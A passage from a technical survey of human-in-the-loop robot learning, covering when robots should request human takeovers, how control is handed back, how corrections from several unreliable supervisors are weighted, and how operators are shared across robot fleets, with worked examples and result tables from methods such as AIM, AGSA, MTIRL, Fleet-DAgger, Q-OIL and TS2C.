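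People may also wait longer to take over as training goes on. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) points out that supervisors of an improving robot may come to trust it to correct small mistakes, and so step in late when it doesn't. Suppose a robot veers off its path and the person waits until it is about to hit a tree. The robot then learns from the recording to avoid trees, although its mistake was leaving the path.

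Robot gating frees the person for much of the run, but the alarm often depends on the same data as the policy. If the policy mistakes a glass door for open corridor, the alarm may well miss the door too. Each alarm also interrupts someone, which matters even more when one person looks after a fleet. *LazyDAgger* (2021) therefore counts how often control changes hands. In tests that included a robot arm handling fabric, it cut this number by up to 79% compared with an earlier robot-gated method.

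### Signals for calling a person

One signal for switching control is disagreement among several networks trained for the same task. They tend to give similar commands in familiar states and different ones in unfamiliar states. HG-DAgger recorded this disagreement as "doubt" but didn't use it to switch control. Ensemble-DAgger hands control to the expert when the variance of the commands exceeds a threshold. In one driving test with five networks, the threshold was 0.001, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1.

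Networks can also output the same wrong command. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes a moment when the car in front suddenly turned right. A supervisor would have taken over, but the disagreement between the networks stayed low. Later, the disagreement was high on a bend that the robot's car could handle by itself.

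*Novelty*, the distance between the current state and the training data, has a similar weakness. A box that the robot has hit twenty times is no longer novel. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) therefore combines novelty with *risk*, estimated from how likely the robot is to complete its task. This can catch familiar states where the robot is likely to fail, but Xue and colleagues note that the method needs a reward for reaching the goal, which the corridor robot didn't have.

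A program can also learn to predict when a person would step in, as LaND did with disengagements. Such a program learns the supervisor's habits along with their judgement. Xue and colleagues examined one in a driving simulator and found that it predicted a high probability of intervention at a safe moment near a danger zone. They suspect it learned this from overcautious people.

The simplest signal is a lack of progress. For example, a robot can call for help if it has moved less than four centimetres in 12 seconds. This resembles what people do, but it can't warn of a collision, because a robot driving at a wall at full speed is still making progress.

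### AIM: predicting what the person would override

AIM (Adaptive Intervention Mechanism), from the team behind PPL, learns a proxy value that is high for actions a person would override. Its signs are therefore the reverse of PVP's. Training works as follows:

1. An expert supervises the first one or two runs in the usual human-gated way.
2. The program uses these takeovers to train the proxy value.
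3. The robot drives alone. If the value of its proposed action exceeds a threshold β, it requests help.
4. The expert drives until the robot's proposals are close to the expert's commands. The program adds the new commands to its data, and retrains the policy and the proxy value.

For every state in which the expert has driven, the program minimises

(Q(s, a_human) + 1)² + f · (Q(s, a_robot) − 1)²

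where f is 1 if ‖a_robot − a_human‖² > ε, and 0 otherwise. The expert's action gets the label −1, and the robot's gets +1 if it differs enough. The robot's action here is what the *current* policy would do in that state, so the labels change as the robot learns.

Suppose the expert steered −0.5 to pass a box where the robot would have steered 0, and ε is 0.04. The squared difference is 0.25, so the robot's action gets a label of +1. Once the robot has learned to steer −0.4, the squared difference is 0.01 and its action no longer gets that label. The value of steering −0.4 then falls towards −1, the value of steering −0.5.

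A second loss spreads these values to earlier steps, as in PVP4Real, so that the robot can ask for help before it gets into trouble. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps a second, a predicted override one second ahead keeps 90% of its value. The published formula uses the highest value among the possible next actions, which in AIM belongs to the action the expert would be most likely to override. Taken literally, this makes the value of each action depend on the worst action the robot could take next, however unlikely the robot is to take it.

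The threshold β is the value that 5% of the robot's own stored steps exceed. Researchers still choose the 5%, but they don't have to find a suitable β for each task.

Cai and colleagues explain that requests become rarer because the values fall as the robot learns to act like the expert. This can't be the whole explanation, because β also falls whenever the program recalculates it. Two other effects probably contribute. The stored steps include the robot's early mistakes, so an improved robot less often reaches a state as bad as the worst 5% of those steps. Takeovers also end sooner, because the robot's proposals match the expert's commands after fewer steps.

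On a simple test road, AIM's requests for help became less frequent as training progressed. After 2,000 training steps, they occurred only near some traffic cones and a roadblock. After 3,000 steps, AIM no longer needed help at the roadblock, and after 4,000 it drove without help. ThriftyDAgger's requests were almost continuous on the straight road at first and still occurred near the obstacles after 4,000 steps.

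For the main comparison, each method could use up to 2,000 steps of the expert's attention. The driving tests used new roads in MetaDrive. In the grid task, the robot had to find its way through several rooms and open the doors between them.

| Method | Who starts a takeover | Total steps, driving | Success, driving | Success, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Expert | 2,000 | 61% | 20% |
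| PVP | Expert | 2,000 | 62% | 34% |
| Ensemble-DAgger | Robot | 3,600 | 60% | 38% |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 9,500 | 58% | 42% |
| AIM | Robot | 7,700 | 82% | 63% |

The expert succeeded in 84% of the driving tests and 78% of the grid tests. In the grid task, AIM needed about 400 expert steps, while the two other robot-gated methods used all 2,000.

AIM's lead over ThriftyDAgger is the more informative result. Both learned to drive by imitating about 2,000 expert commands, so AIM seems to have requested them at better moments. The comparison with PVP depends on whether time spent watching counts as expert effort. PVP's expert had to watch every step but drove for only about 400, so AIM had far more commands to imitate. The figure for Ensemble-DAgger may be unreliable because its average route completion, 54%, is lower than its success rate, which should not be possible.

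AIM's car also drove about 5,800 steps with nobody watching, which would be dangerous on a real road.

The expert in these tests was a neural network that responded instantly. In the first runs, it took over whenever its action differed enough from the robot's, the same rule that AIM's labels assume. Real people may behave differently. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people step in when progress stalls, and built a simulated supervisor that does the same. On robot-arm tasks, it ranked six learning algorithms in the same order as real people did, while a supervisor that reacted to single bad actions matched them less well. AIM's advantage might therefore shrink with a real supervisor.

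### AGSA: rating the robot's requests

AGSA (Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy), the method Xue and colleagues developed, trains the gate on people's opinions of its requests. The gate is a second reinforcement learner with two actions, requesting help and carrying on. When it requests help, the person does three things:

1. They say whether the request was justified.
2. They drive for a fixed number of steps.
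3. They say whether this takeover went better or worse than the previous one, or about the same.

The program turns the comparisons into a score r_ψ using the Bradley–Terry model. The gate's reward is then

r_gate = I(s) + λ · Σ r_ψ(s, a)

Here I(s) is the person's rating of the request, the sum covers the steps that follow the gate's decision, and λ sets the weight of the comparisons. The comparisons mattered more than the ratings in a test with a simulated walking robot. Removing the comparisons lowered the robot's score from 118 to 36, while removing the ratings lowered it to 100.

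The policy learns from takeovers as in RLIF, except that the program leaves the person's own driving out of the policy's training data.

Xue and colleagues tested this in MetaDrive with students who knew little or nothing about the simulator. To imitate remote control over a poor connection, they added random delays and speed-ups. Each method trained for 20,000 steps, and the cars then drove alone:

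| Method | Steps needing the person | Safety cost in training | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 20,000 | 64 | 17% |
| RLIF | 20,000 | 63 | 19% |
| Ensemble-DAgger | 17,300 | 55 | 0% |
| Gate that predicts the person's takeovers | 9,400 | 66 | 0% |
| AGSA | 7,900 | 51 | 40% |

The car whose supervisor was away most of the time had fewer accidents than the cars that people watched throughout. The delays may explain this, since they make it harder to take over in time but don't affect a judgement given afterwards. The results come from three training runs per method. The car also completed 40% of its routes and had nearly six safety violations per test drive, so it is far from roadworthy.

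In AGSA, people rate only the requests that the gate makes. If the gate makes no request as the car heads for a barrier, no rating marks that as a mistake. The score learned from comparisons may partly make up for this, but it comes from stretches in which a person was driving.

### Part-time help for a robot that has finished learning

Some studies examine the timing of requests for help separately from learning to navigate. In *Learning When to Ask for Help*, Igbinedion and Karaman (2023) added a small network to a trained robot to decide when it should ask. The robot had to reach a given point in Habitat, a simulator of building interiors, using a camera, GPS and a compass.

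A simulated expert that always knew the shortest path answered the requests during training. The network earned reward for progress and for reaching the goal by a direct route, and lost reward according to the share of steps the expert took. A real person answered the requests in the tests.

The main measure was *path-weighted success*, which is 1 if the robot reaches the goal by the shortest route, lower if it takes a detour and 0 if it fails. Help raised the average from 0.64 to 0.84, with the person controlling 21% of the path. The study reports this 20-point increase as a 20% gain. However, its tables give 0.56 for the robot alone, which would make the gain 28 points. There were only ten test runs. The robot completed seven alone and all ten with help.

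Igbinedion (2023), in a revised version of *Learning When to Ask for Help*, varied the penalty for using the expert, which was again simulated:

| Penalty weight | Share of steps by the expert | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 91% |
| 1 | 13% | 62% |
| Robot alone | 0% | 52% |

With the middle setting, less than half as much help produced nearly the same success. A real person then helped the robot navigate a simulated copy of a university building that was new to it. The robot completed 13 of 14 runs with the person controlling 23% of the steps, compared with 9 of 100 runs on its own. Its navigation policy stayed frozen in both versions of the study, so the robot didn't learn from the help and would need just as much in future.

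*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) later reported a test with a real four-legged robot. Twenty people supervised a Boston Dynamics Spot as it explored, while also checking the objects it identified. A learned gate predicted how much progress the robot would make by itself and how much help would add. People explored an average of 678 square metres with this gate, compared with 596 using fixed rules for stalled progress and 569 with no alerts. The gate also raised fewer alerts than the fixed rules, 10.7 per session instead of 17, and participants reported the lowest workload when using it. This robot wasn't learning to navigate either, but the study shows that real people can benefit from better-timed requests.

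### Do gating rules work in new settings?

A gate that works on one set of roads may not work elsewhere. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark to test this, called YRC-Bench (Yield and Request Control). It covers 19 environments: three navigation tasks on a grid, 11 video games and five robot-arm tasks. The robot has mastered one version of each task and must then do a harder or unfamiliar one, but it can ask a simulated expert to take over. The gate is trained without access to the expert.

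The score subtracts a penalty for each step the expert takes. Danesh and colleagues tried penalties from zero up to roughly the average reward per step and combined the results. At the highest penalty, a robot that always leaves the task to the expert scores about zero.

None of the 23 methods came first in more than three environments. Calling the expert at random, with a probability tuned in advance, often did as well as more elaborate rules. Rules that used a measure of the policy's confidence, such as the gap between its two most likely actions, clearly beat a novelty detector in ten environments.

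Most of the gates compare a single number with a threshold, which seems too simple. When Danesh and colleagues instead trained a neural network as the gate, with access to the expert and the test tasks, performance rose substantially in ten environments. This shows how much gates could improve, though a robot wouldn't normally have that access.

The result for random requests also makes the earlier comparisons less conclusive. Neither AIM nor AGSA was compared with a gate that requested help equally often but at random, so part of their advantage could come from how much help they requested. Random requests would still be a poor choice in traffic. The benchmark measures average reward, which can be high even when a gate fails to request help at the one moment it is most needed.

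### When a program does the rescuing

Two systems from 2026 hand most interventions to a program. Both were tested only on robot arms. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, estimate how close the arm is to completing its task, as a value V between 0 and 1, and calculate

R = (1 − V) · Σ γ^i · (ε − ΔV_i)

ΔV_i is the change in V i steps ago, and ε is the change expected per step. If V stays at 0.4 for five steps, with ε = 0.02 and γ = 0.9, R is about 0.05. If V rises by 0.02 at every step, R is 0. When R gets high enough, the program looks up a similar failure in its memory of past interventions and steers the arm towards a good state that followed that failure.

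Over five tasks, this reduced the share of steps under human control from 34.3% to 14.6% and raised the success rate from 81% to 88%.

In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) let a program choose among three controllers: the learning policy, a routine that steers back to a demonstrated path, and a scripted routine for the task. The program learns the value of each controller during training. People controlled only 0.77% of the steps, but people and the two routines together controlled 56%, so the policy controlled less than half. On one task, the policy's share rose from 36% to 91% as it learned. On two tasks, the robot succeeded 88% and 85% of the time when the program used what it had learned to choose controllers, compared with 75% and 80% when it chose them with fixed probabilities. Without the scripted routine, success on both tasks fell to zero.

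For this to work in navigation, waiting would have to be safe or the alarm would have to come early. These systems detect a lasting lack of progress, which suits an arm that keeps missing a socket, but a car can go from good progress to a collision in under a second. A navigating robot would therefore need a separate warning of danger, and the warning would have to come even earlier if a person must respond. In the Spot study, an average of 11 seconds passed between an alert and the robot exploring effectively again. That delay does little harm when a robot is stuck in a passage, but a car at 50 km/h covers about 150 metres in that time.

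The recovery would also have to keep working as the surroundings change, since a spot that was free during a past intervention may now have a pedestrian in it. Someone would also have to provide a reliable automatic helper, such as a planner with an accurate map. If the robot has such a planner, letting it drive may be simpler, unless it is too slow or needs sensors that the finished robot won't have.

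Deng and colleagues acknowledge that people are still needed for rare and unsafe failures. Those failures matter most in navigation, and a supervisor with so little else to do may miss them.

### Giving control back

A program has more information for ending a takeover than for starting one, because it can compare the robot's proposals with what the person is actually doing. AIM returns control when

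‖a_robot − a_human‖² ≤ ε

where ε is the average squared difference between the expert's commands in the first supervised runs and what the robot would have done in the same states. The program calculates ε once, before the robot starts driving alone, so the standard stays the same as the robot improves.

Agreement at a single step can be misleading. Suppose a person steers the corridor robot around a box and briefly drives straight while passing it. If the robot always proposes going straight, its proposal now matches the person's action, and it gets control back beside the box. Requiring agreement for a full second would help, but would keep the person at the controls longer.

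AGSA fixes the length of each takeover in advance, but the best length is hard to guess. For a simulated hopping robot, increasing it from four steps to ten reduced the average score from 94 to 31. In the first Habitat study, a limit of 25 steps gave a success rate of 100%, while a limit of 50 gave 90% and required more human control. More help wasn't always better because the person sometimes took a less direct route than the robot would have.

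The gates in YRC-Bench decide who has control at every step, so they can return it to the robot's policy whenever they estimate that the policy can manage. UniIntervene++ tests this ability directly by regularly running the policy alone for a short period. The periods get longer if the arm makes enough progress along the demonstrated path several times in a row, and shorter if it strays too far. On a vehicle, each test would need enough free space for the policy to fail safely.

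In a human-gated scheme, the person returns control when they think the robot is ready. They can check that the path ahead is clear, but they can't see what the robot is about to do unless a display like PPL's row of dots shows them. They also can't see what a policy with memory has retained from the time while they were driving.

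## How is guidance from several or unreliable people combined?

The robot has to train on recordings of human takeovers together with the rest of its experience. Some methods, such as DAgger, add new corrections to a growing dataset. Others balance human and robot experience within each training batch, or merge the judgements of several people who disagree about the same action. Each approach goes wrong in a different way if the people are unreliable.

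### Keeping every correction

DAgger never discards a correction. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, write the rule as

D(t+1) = D(t) ∪ D_human(t)

where D(t) is the dataset so far and D_human(t) is what people have just added. After three rounds of 500 corrections, the policy trains on all 1,500. If it trained only on the latest 500, it would learn about its current mistakes and could forget how to avoid the old ones.

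The drawback is that a bad correction from the first round is still there in the tenth. Good corrections can also clash. Suppose one supervisor passes boxes on the left, steering −0.5, and another passes them on the right, steering +0.5. A network that minimises the squared error will output the average, 0, and the robot will drive straight into the box. Similarly, Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people's corrections to simulated robot arms often differed from what the trained robot eventually did in the same position. The researchers think this is mainly because a task can have several solutions, such as gripping an object from the left or the right.

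### How much of each batch should come from people?

Suppose a robot has stored 2,000 steps, 200 of them from takeovers. If the program draws training examples uniformly, takeovers make up 10% of each batch. If it draws half of each batch from takeovers, as PVP4Real does with its two buffers, it uses each takeover step nine times as often as each of the robot's own steps.

*Learning from Mistakes* uses a smaller share of takeover data. Its driving model had already trained on about 3.1 million frames, and new data could overwrite what it had learned, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. In the imitation stage, the program therefore draws 20% of its examples from takeovers and the second before each one, and 80% from the original data. If there were 31,000 takeover frames, the program would still use each one 25 times as often as an original frame.

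The supervisor in these experiments was a program with full knowledge of the simulator. Before the model chooses a path, it writes a short sentence describing its planned action. In the second before a takeover, the supervisor has not yet shown the car what to do, so it corrects only this sentence, for example to an instruction to stop and avoid a collision.

If a fixed share of each training batch, such as half, comes from human takeovers, an unreliable supervisor's clumsy corrections might still fill that share long after the robot has learned to drive better. Teegavarapu and colleagues sample uniformly instead, so takeovers lose influence as they become rarer.

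### Three people judge one turn

Suppose three people watch the corridor robot turn left at a box, and each says whether the turn was good. The first person is right 90% of the time, and the other two are each right 60% of the time. The first says "good" and the others say "bad".

By majority vote, the turn was bad. Weighting each vote by the person's accuracy doesn't change this, because 0.6 + 0.6 is more than 0.9. But adding up accuracies gives the less reliable people too much influence. Someone who is right 50% of the time is only guessing, so their vote should have zero weight.

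Bayes' rule gives the correct weights. For each person, it compares how likely their answer would be if the turn was good with how likely it would be if the turn was bad. The first person says "good" 90% of the time when a turn is good and 10% of the time when it is bad, so their answer multiplies the odds by 9. Each of the others is 1.5 times as likely to say "bad" about a bad turn as about a good one, so each divides the odds by 1.5:

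odds that the turn was good = 9 / (1.5 × 1.5) = 4

That is an 80% chance. It would take six people with an accuracy of 60% to outvote the first person.

The calculation starts with even odds that a turn is good. If 80% of an untrained robot's turns are bad, the odds start at 1 to 4, and the same three answers raise them only to even.

It also assumes that people make their mistakes independently. If the two less accurate people watch the same blurry video and always give the same answer, the second adds no information, and the odds are 9 / 1.5 = 6, a probability of 86%. If the second person copies the first person's answer half the time and otherwise judges independently, the probability is 84%. In this example, ignoring the correlation makes the program slightly too cautious.

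A program becomes overconfident if it treats people's errors as independent when they are shared. If three people who are each right 80% of the time all approve of a turn, independent errors would give odds of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1 that the turn is right, or 98%. If the three always answer alike, the chance is still only 80%, and adding a hundred more people like them won't raise it. Supervisors of the same robot probably share many errors because they look at the same camera image. If one of them can't see a glass door in it, the others likely can't either.

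### Learning whom to trust

In practice, nobody knows in advance that one supervisor is right 90% of the time. Guo, Norman and Gerding (2022), in *MTIRL*, estimate this while the robot learns. MTIRL (Multi-Trainer Interactive Reinforcement Learning) asks several people whether an action was the best one and turns their answers into a single positive or negative reward. It keeps two totals for each person, α for agreeing with the group's verdict and β for disagreeing, and calculates

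trust = (α + 1) / (α + β + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (α + β + 2)

A newcomer has a trust of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 1. While everyone has a trust of 0.5, Bayes' rule gives 50% whatever they answer, so MTIRL needs another way to start. It mixes the Bayesian result with the accuracy-weighted vote:

P(good) = (1 − u) × Bayesian probability + u × weighted vote

Here u is the average uncertainty of the people who answered. At first the vote decides, and Bayes' rule gradually takes over.

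Suppose the three people above have α = 17, 11 and 11 and β = 1, 7 and 7. Their trust is then 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, and their uncertainty is 0.1. The Bayesian probability is 80% and the weighted vote gives 0.9 / 2.1, or 43%, so the mixture gives 76% and the verdict is "good". MTIRL's confidence in this verdict is the difference between 76% and 24%, or about 0.53. It adds that amount to the first person's α and to each of the other two people's β, which lowers the trust of those two from 0.60 to 0.58.

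The program is never told whether the turn was actually good. It rates people as more reliable when they agree with its estimates, and those estimates depend on its reliability ratings. Guo and colleagues therefore assume that more than half of the people do better than guessing. If most of them share a mistake early on, the program could rate the one person who was right as unreliable.

Guo and colleagues compared MTIRL's rule with the simpler ones on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Each of 50 simulated trainers had a 10% chance of answering any given question, so a question typically got about five answers. The team varied the trainers' average accuracy from 51% to 100% and how much the trainers differed from each other, and ran each setting 100 times.

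MTIRL's rule was the most accurate in nearly every setting, and its results varied less than those of Bayes' rule alone. Simple voting did slightly better when all trainers were equally accurate and right less than 75% of the time, presumably because there is then nothing to learn about whom to trust, and the estimates only add noise. Of 900 statistical comparisons, 487 were significant, so in many settings the choice of rule made no clear difference. The simulated trainers made their errors independently, which favours a rule that assumes independent errors.

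### Asking again

In the second test, a simulated agent had to reach a goal on a 10-by-10 grid without stepping off a cliff. Five simulated trainers judged its moves, and their verdicts were its only reward. Querying all five about every step would require a lot of feedback, so MTIRL stores each verdict and reuses it when the agent makes the same move from the same square. It still queries the trainers again with probability 1 − c, where c is its confidence in the stored verdict, so at a confidence of 0.53 it does so 47% of the time.

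This worked better than either never asking again or asking at every step when the trainers' average accuracy was between about 55% and 90%. Asking at every step took roughly ten times as many questions. An agent that never asked again could get stuck in a loop after a single wrong verdict, and with trainers below 80% accuracy it took almost twice as many steps to train.

Five simulated trainers with an average accuracy of 70% brought the agent about 90% of the way to the best solution, compared with about 70% for one trainer. But five trainers give up to five times as many answers. The simulated trainers also answered independently each time, so asking again could correct a mistake, whereas a real person who misses a glass door once will probably miss it again.

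### Checking people against the robot's own experience

If the robot also has an ordinary reward, the program can use it to judge its trainers. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, estimate an accuracy C for each trainer in this way. The program alternates between two steps:

1. It estimates the probability P that an action is the best one, using both the trainer's ratings and what the robot has learned from its reward.
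2. It updates the trainer's accuracy to the share of ratings that were probably right.

If the trainer has rated an action "right" h₊ times and "wrong" h₋ times, the second step is

C = (P · h₊ + (1 − P) · h₋) / (h₊ + h₋)

Suppose a trainer approved of a left turn four times and disapproved once, and the program is 90% sure that turning left is best. Then C = (0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1) / 5 = 0.74. The program repeats the two steps until the estimate settles and averages the results over the states the robot visits. It then multiplies the probabilities all the trainers suggest by those the robot has learned itself, and the robot chooses its actions from the product.

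In a small version of the game Pac-Man, eight simulated trainers had accuracies from 20% to 90%, and each commented on about a fifth of the moves. The estimates of their accuracies all converged to the true values. The agent learned faster than one without trainers, and faster than one that assumed every trainer was right 80% of the time.

A trainer with an accuracy of 20% was about as useful as one with 80%, because the program can reverse a trainer's answers once it identifies them as usually wrong. Only trainers with an accuracy close to 50% are useless. On a real robot, this reversal might make the ratings usable when someone has mixed up the two buttons.

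The robot has to learn from its own experience which actions work before it can estimate how accurate each trainer is, so this method suits a robot that can safely make some mistakes. It wouldn't work for the corridor robot, which has no reward. The method also assumes each trainer is equally accurate in all situations, though someone may judge open spaces well and narrow doorways badly. Yamagata and colleagues suggest estimating accuracy separately for groups of states.

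### Fifty people's preferences

Both of these methods used only simulated trainers, whereas Ji and Chen's Pref-GUIDE used ratings that 50 real people had given simulated agents in the GUIDE study. People use rating scales differently, so averaging the raw numbers would mix up their standards. Pref-GUIDE instead trains a separate reward model on each person's preferences. Each of the 50 models then votes on which of two short stretches of behaviour is better, including stretches never seen by the person whose preferences it was trained on.

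The program turns the votes into a label between 0 and 1, which it uses to train a final reward model. If 40 models prefer A and 10 prefer B, the label is 0.8. Under the Bradley–Terry model, training gives A a score about 1.4 points higher than B's. A vote of 26 to 24 gives a label of 0.52 and a difference of 0.08 points. Majority voting would give both cases a label of 1, the same as a unanimous vote.

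These graded labels worked better than majority labels on all three tasks. Training one model on everybody's preferences did better in Bowling, but not in the two maze tasks. Ji and Chen explain that different people then give conflicting labels to similar behaviour. In the maze tasks, the voting method also outperformed the expert-designed reward.

Voting also worked about equally well with all 50 people and with only the 15 who had scored best in cognitive tests. The 15 best scorers sided with the majority about as often as the 15 worst, casting 30% to 31% of the winning votes compared with 29% to 30%. A rule like MTIRL's, which measures trust by agreement, would therefore hardly have distinguished between the two groups, even though the best scorers' own ratings trained better agents.

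### A few operators, many robots

When one team supervises a fleet of robots, people's attention is the scarce resource. Hoque and colleagues studied how to divide that attention among the robots. They name Waymo, Zoox and Amazon among the companies whose robots call remote operators for help. In the fleets they studied, all the robots use the same policy, so a correction given to one robot trains all of them.

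Fleet-DAgger gives each robot a priority score at every step and sends any free operator to the robot with the highest score. The operator has to stay for a minimum time, so that people don't jump back and forth between robots. Hoque and colleagues' own scoring rule, C.U.R. (Constraint-Uncertainty-Risk), ranks the robots in this order:

1. Robots that can't continue and need a reset, such as one that has fallen over.
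2. Robots whose policy is uncertain, because an ensemble of networks disagrees.
3. Robots that are likely to need a reset soon.

Early in training, stuck robots have to wait, because operators can teach the fleet more by driving robots than by repeatedly resetting ones that will fail again.

To compare rules, Hoque and colleagues defined the *return on human effort*:

ROHE = (M / N) × total reward / (1 + total human time)

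M is the number of people and N is the number of robots. In the experiments, the total reward was the number of completed tasks, and human time was measured in hundreds of steps. If ten people help 100 robots for 10,400 steps in total, and the fleet completes 1,050 tasks, the result is 0.1 × 1,050 / (1 + 104) = 1.

The main tests had 100 simulated robots and ten simulated operators. The robots had to walk on two legs, walk on four legs or turn a cube in one hand. C.U.R. achieved the highest return in all three tasks, up to 8.8 times that of another rule. One of the rules it beat assigned operators at random and gave about the same total amount of help, which shows that choosing the right robot matters as well as the amount of help. The tests of AIM and AGSA lacked this comparison.

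The advantage was small in a test where two real people supervised four real robot arms pushing a block to a target. Hoque and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is a poor guide when real people supervise. A person may choose arbitrarily between two equally good pushes, which makes the networks' predictions differ. Two supervisors who steer a robot past a box on different sides would have the same effect.

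C.U.R. would have to order its priorities differently for vehicles. It puts risk last, but a car heading for a pedestrian needs help more urgently than a robot that has fallen over. There must also be enough operators for busy moments. If each of 100 robots independently needs help 5% of the time, more than ten need it at once about 1% of the time. This rises to 42% if each needs help 10% of the time. Robots with the same policy may also fail together, for example when it starts to rain.

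Fleet-DAgger assumes that all operators are equally good, switch between robots instantly and always understand the situation. *IIFL* (2023) extends fleet learning to supervisors who differ from each other.

### Many drivers on real robots

None of these experiments combined several people's judgements to train a real navigating robot. The evidence for reliability weighting comes entirely from simulated trainers. Pref-GUIDE's agents were trained in video games and simulated mazes, and the real robots in Fleet-DAgger were robot arms.

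On real navigating robots, the closest thing to combining several people's guidance is pooling their driving data. For *OpenBot-Fleet* (2024), 72 crowd workers drove small robots through living rooms, bedrooms and kitchens. Despite detailed instructions, the quality of the data varied with the workers' experience and motivation. *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) uses remote driving from 35 countries. The team kept 4,565 of about 8,000 hours after removing stretches in which the robot stood still or sensor data were missing.

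The drivers gave demonstrations rather than intervening in a robot's learning, and nobody had to resolve a disagreement between two drivers in the same situation. A filter that removes data from stationary robots also can't detect a driver who steers badly, and it may remove the moments when a careful driver stopped to let someone pass.

### When the correction is worse than the mistake

Even a single supervisor can be unreliable. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu and colleagues used action values from a well-trained policy to judge people's corrections to a simulated robot arm. Depending on the participant, the person's action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. The arm ended up further from its goal than it started in 30.1% of takeovers.

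A correction that is better 60% of the time multiplies the odds by only 1.5, like a vote from one of the less reliable people in the earlier example. PVP4Real would still label the person's action +1 and the robot's −1. But the 51.8% to 69.9% range may understate people's skill, because the reference policy could undervalue a good solution that differs from its own. All the participants already had experience controlling robots remotely, so beginners might do worse.

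Q-OIL (Q-Optimistic Intervention Learning) treats a correction as worth trying, without assuming it is right. The robot receives an ordinary task reward plus a small bonus b for each step of a takeover. This would normally encourage the robot to provoke takeovers, the problem that IARL solved with a penalty. If b is 0.1, the discount factor is 0.9 and a takeover lasts ten steps, the bonuses would raise the value of the robot's mistake just before the takeover by up to 0.59.

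Q-OIL avoids this with two value networks. One learns only from the task reward:

target for Q_task = r + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

The other includes the bonus, but takes the value of everything that follows from the first network:

target for Q_optimistic = r + bonus + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

The bonus therefore raises the value of the person's actions but never the value of the mistake that came before them. The policy chooses actions with a high optimistic value and also copies the person a little. If a correction turns out badly, the low task reward can outweigh the bonus.

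In a simple navigation test on a 20 by 20 grid with a simulated supervisor who made mistakes, an agent with one value network got stuck, while an agent with two learned an efficient route. On a real robot arm, Q-OIL succeeded 10 to 50 percentage points more often than the other methods, with almost 30% less human effort.

Q-OIL also helped on two tasks for a pair of real robot arms that started from a pretrained model. The arms put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of trials and poured coffee beans from a test tube in 70%, compared with 0% and 30% for a method that combined imitation with ordinary reinforcement learning. The pouring test had only ten trials per method, and Q-OIL has not been tested on a real navigating robot.

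### Moving a driver's correction earlier

Drivers also take over too late or when they didn't need to. *Improving While Deployed*, the driving method that revises recorded paths before learning from them, allows for both errors. The recordings came from cars on public roads in three Chinese cities, so many drivers contributed, but the method doesn't estimate how reliable each one was. It judges the driving instead:

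1. For each moment, the program shifts the driver's correction earlier by 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5 seconds. At 50 km/h, the longest shift starts the correction about 35 metres sooner.
2. It adds the 32 paths that the car itself was considering, with three random variations of each.
3. A neural network scores all these paths. It has learned to prefer paths like those in normal driving and to mark down the recorded path just before a takeover.
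4. The program replaces the recorded path only within the six seconds before a takeover, and only if another path scores clearly higher.
5. The car's planner trains on the revised recordings.

The car's own paths matter because an earlier correction isn't always possible. On a sharply curved ramp, for instance, correcting earlier could take the car off the road. Without the random variations, the car's success rate in simulated tests was 73.2%, compared with 81.5% for the full method.

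The restrictions in the fourth step also helped. With them, the program replaced 34% of the recorded paths before takeovers, and the car passed 81.4% of the tests in that comparison. Without them, the program used any path that scored higher. It replaced 78% of the paths, and the success rate fell to 79.4%. The scoring network also makes mistakes, so the driver's path is sometimes better.

The tests took place in simulated reconstructions of takeovers that the car had not trained on:

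| Situation | Before | Imitating drivers directly | Learning from revised paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 87% | 85% | 93% |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 61% | 79% | 82% |
| Passing an obstacle despite oncoming traffic | 41% | 39% | 51% |
| Junction | 68% | 74% | 77% |
| Left turn across traffic | 43% | 64% | 72% |

Imitating the drivers directly made the car slightly worse when another car cut in, as one would expect if the drivers had reacted late. Some differences are uncertain. For example, the improvement from 41% to 51% is an increase from only 20 to 25 successes in 49 scenes. The other road users repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did, so a real driver might have braked where a simulated one caused a collision, or the reverse.

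### Learning from a worse driver

A supervisor can be useful even if it is consistently less skilled than the robot could become. But if it takes over whenever the two disagree, as many of the simulated experts described earlier do, it can keep the robot from doing better. For example, a car stuck behind a slow vehicle can never overtake if its supervisor would always stay behind.

Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, solve this by comparing results instead of actions. In their method, TS2C (Teacher-Student Shared Control), a *teacher* program takes over from the learning *student* when

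V(s) − Q(s, a_student) > ε

V(s) is the value of letting the teacher drive from now on. Q(s, a_student) is the value of taking the student's action first and then letting the teacher drive. If staying behind has a value of 8, overtaking 9 and swerving off the road 2, then with ε = 1 the teacher allows the student to overtake but prevents the swerve. The teacher also takes over when the estimates from an ensemble of value networks differ widely, since they are then unreliable.

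Xue and colleagues prove that the teacher and student together do nearly as well as the teacher alone, or better:

joint return ≥ teacher's return − (1 − β) · ε / (1 − γ)

where β is the intervention rate, weighted by how much the two drivers differ. With β = 0.2, ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the pair can fall at most 4 points below the teacher. Nothing in the rule stops them from doing better. The guarantee covers training, while the teacher is present, and assumes that the values are accurate.

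In the driving simulator MetaDrive, the team used good, mediocre and poor teachers, taken from different stages of another car's training. Students trained with TS2C reached a similar level with all three within 200,000 steps. With EGPO, an earlier method in which the teacher takes over when its action differs from the student's, students did much worse under the two weaker teachers.

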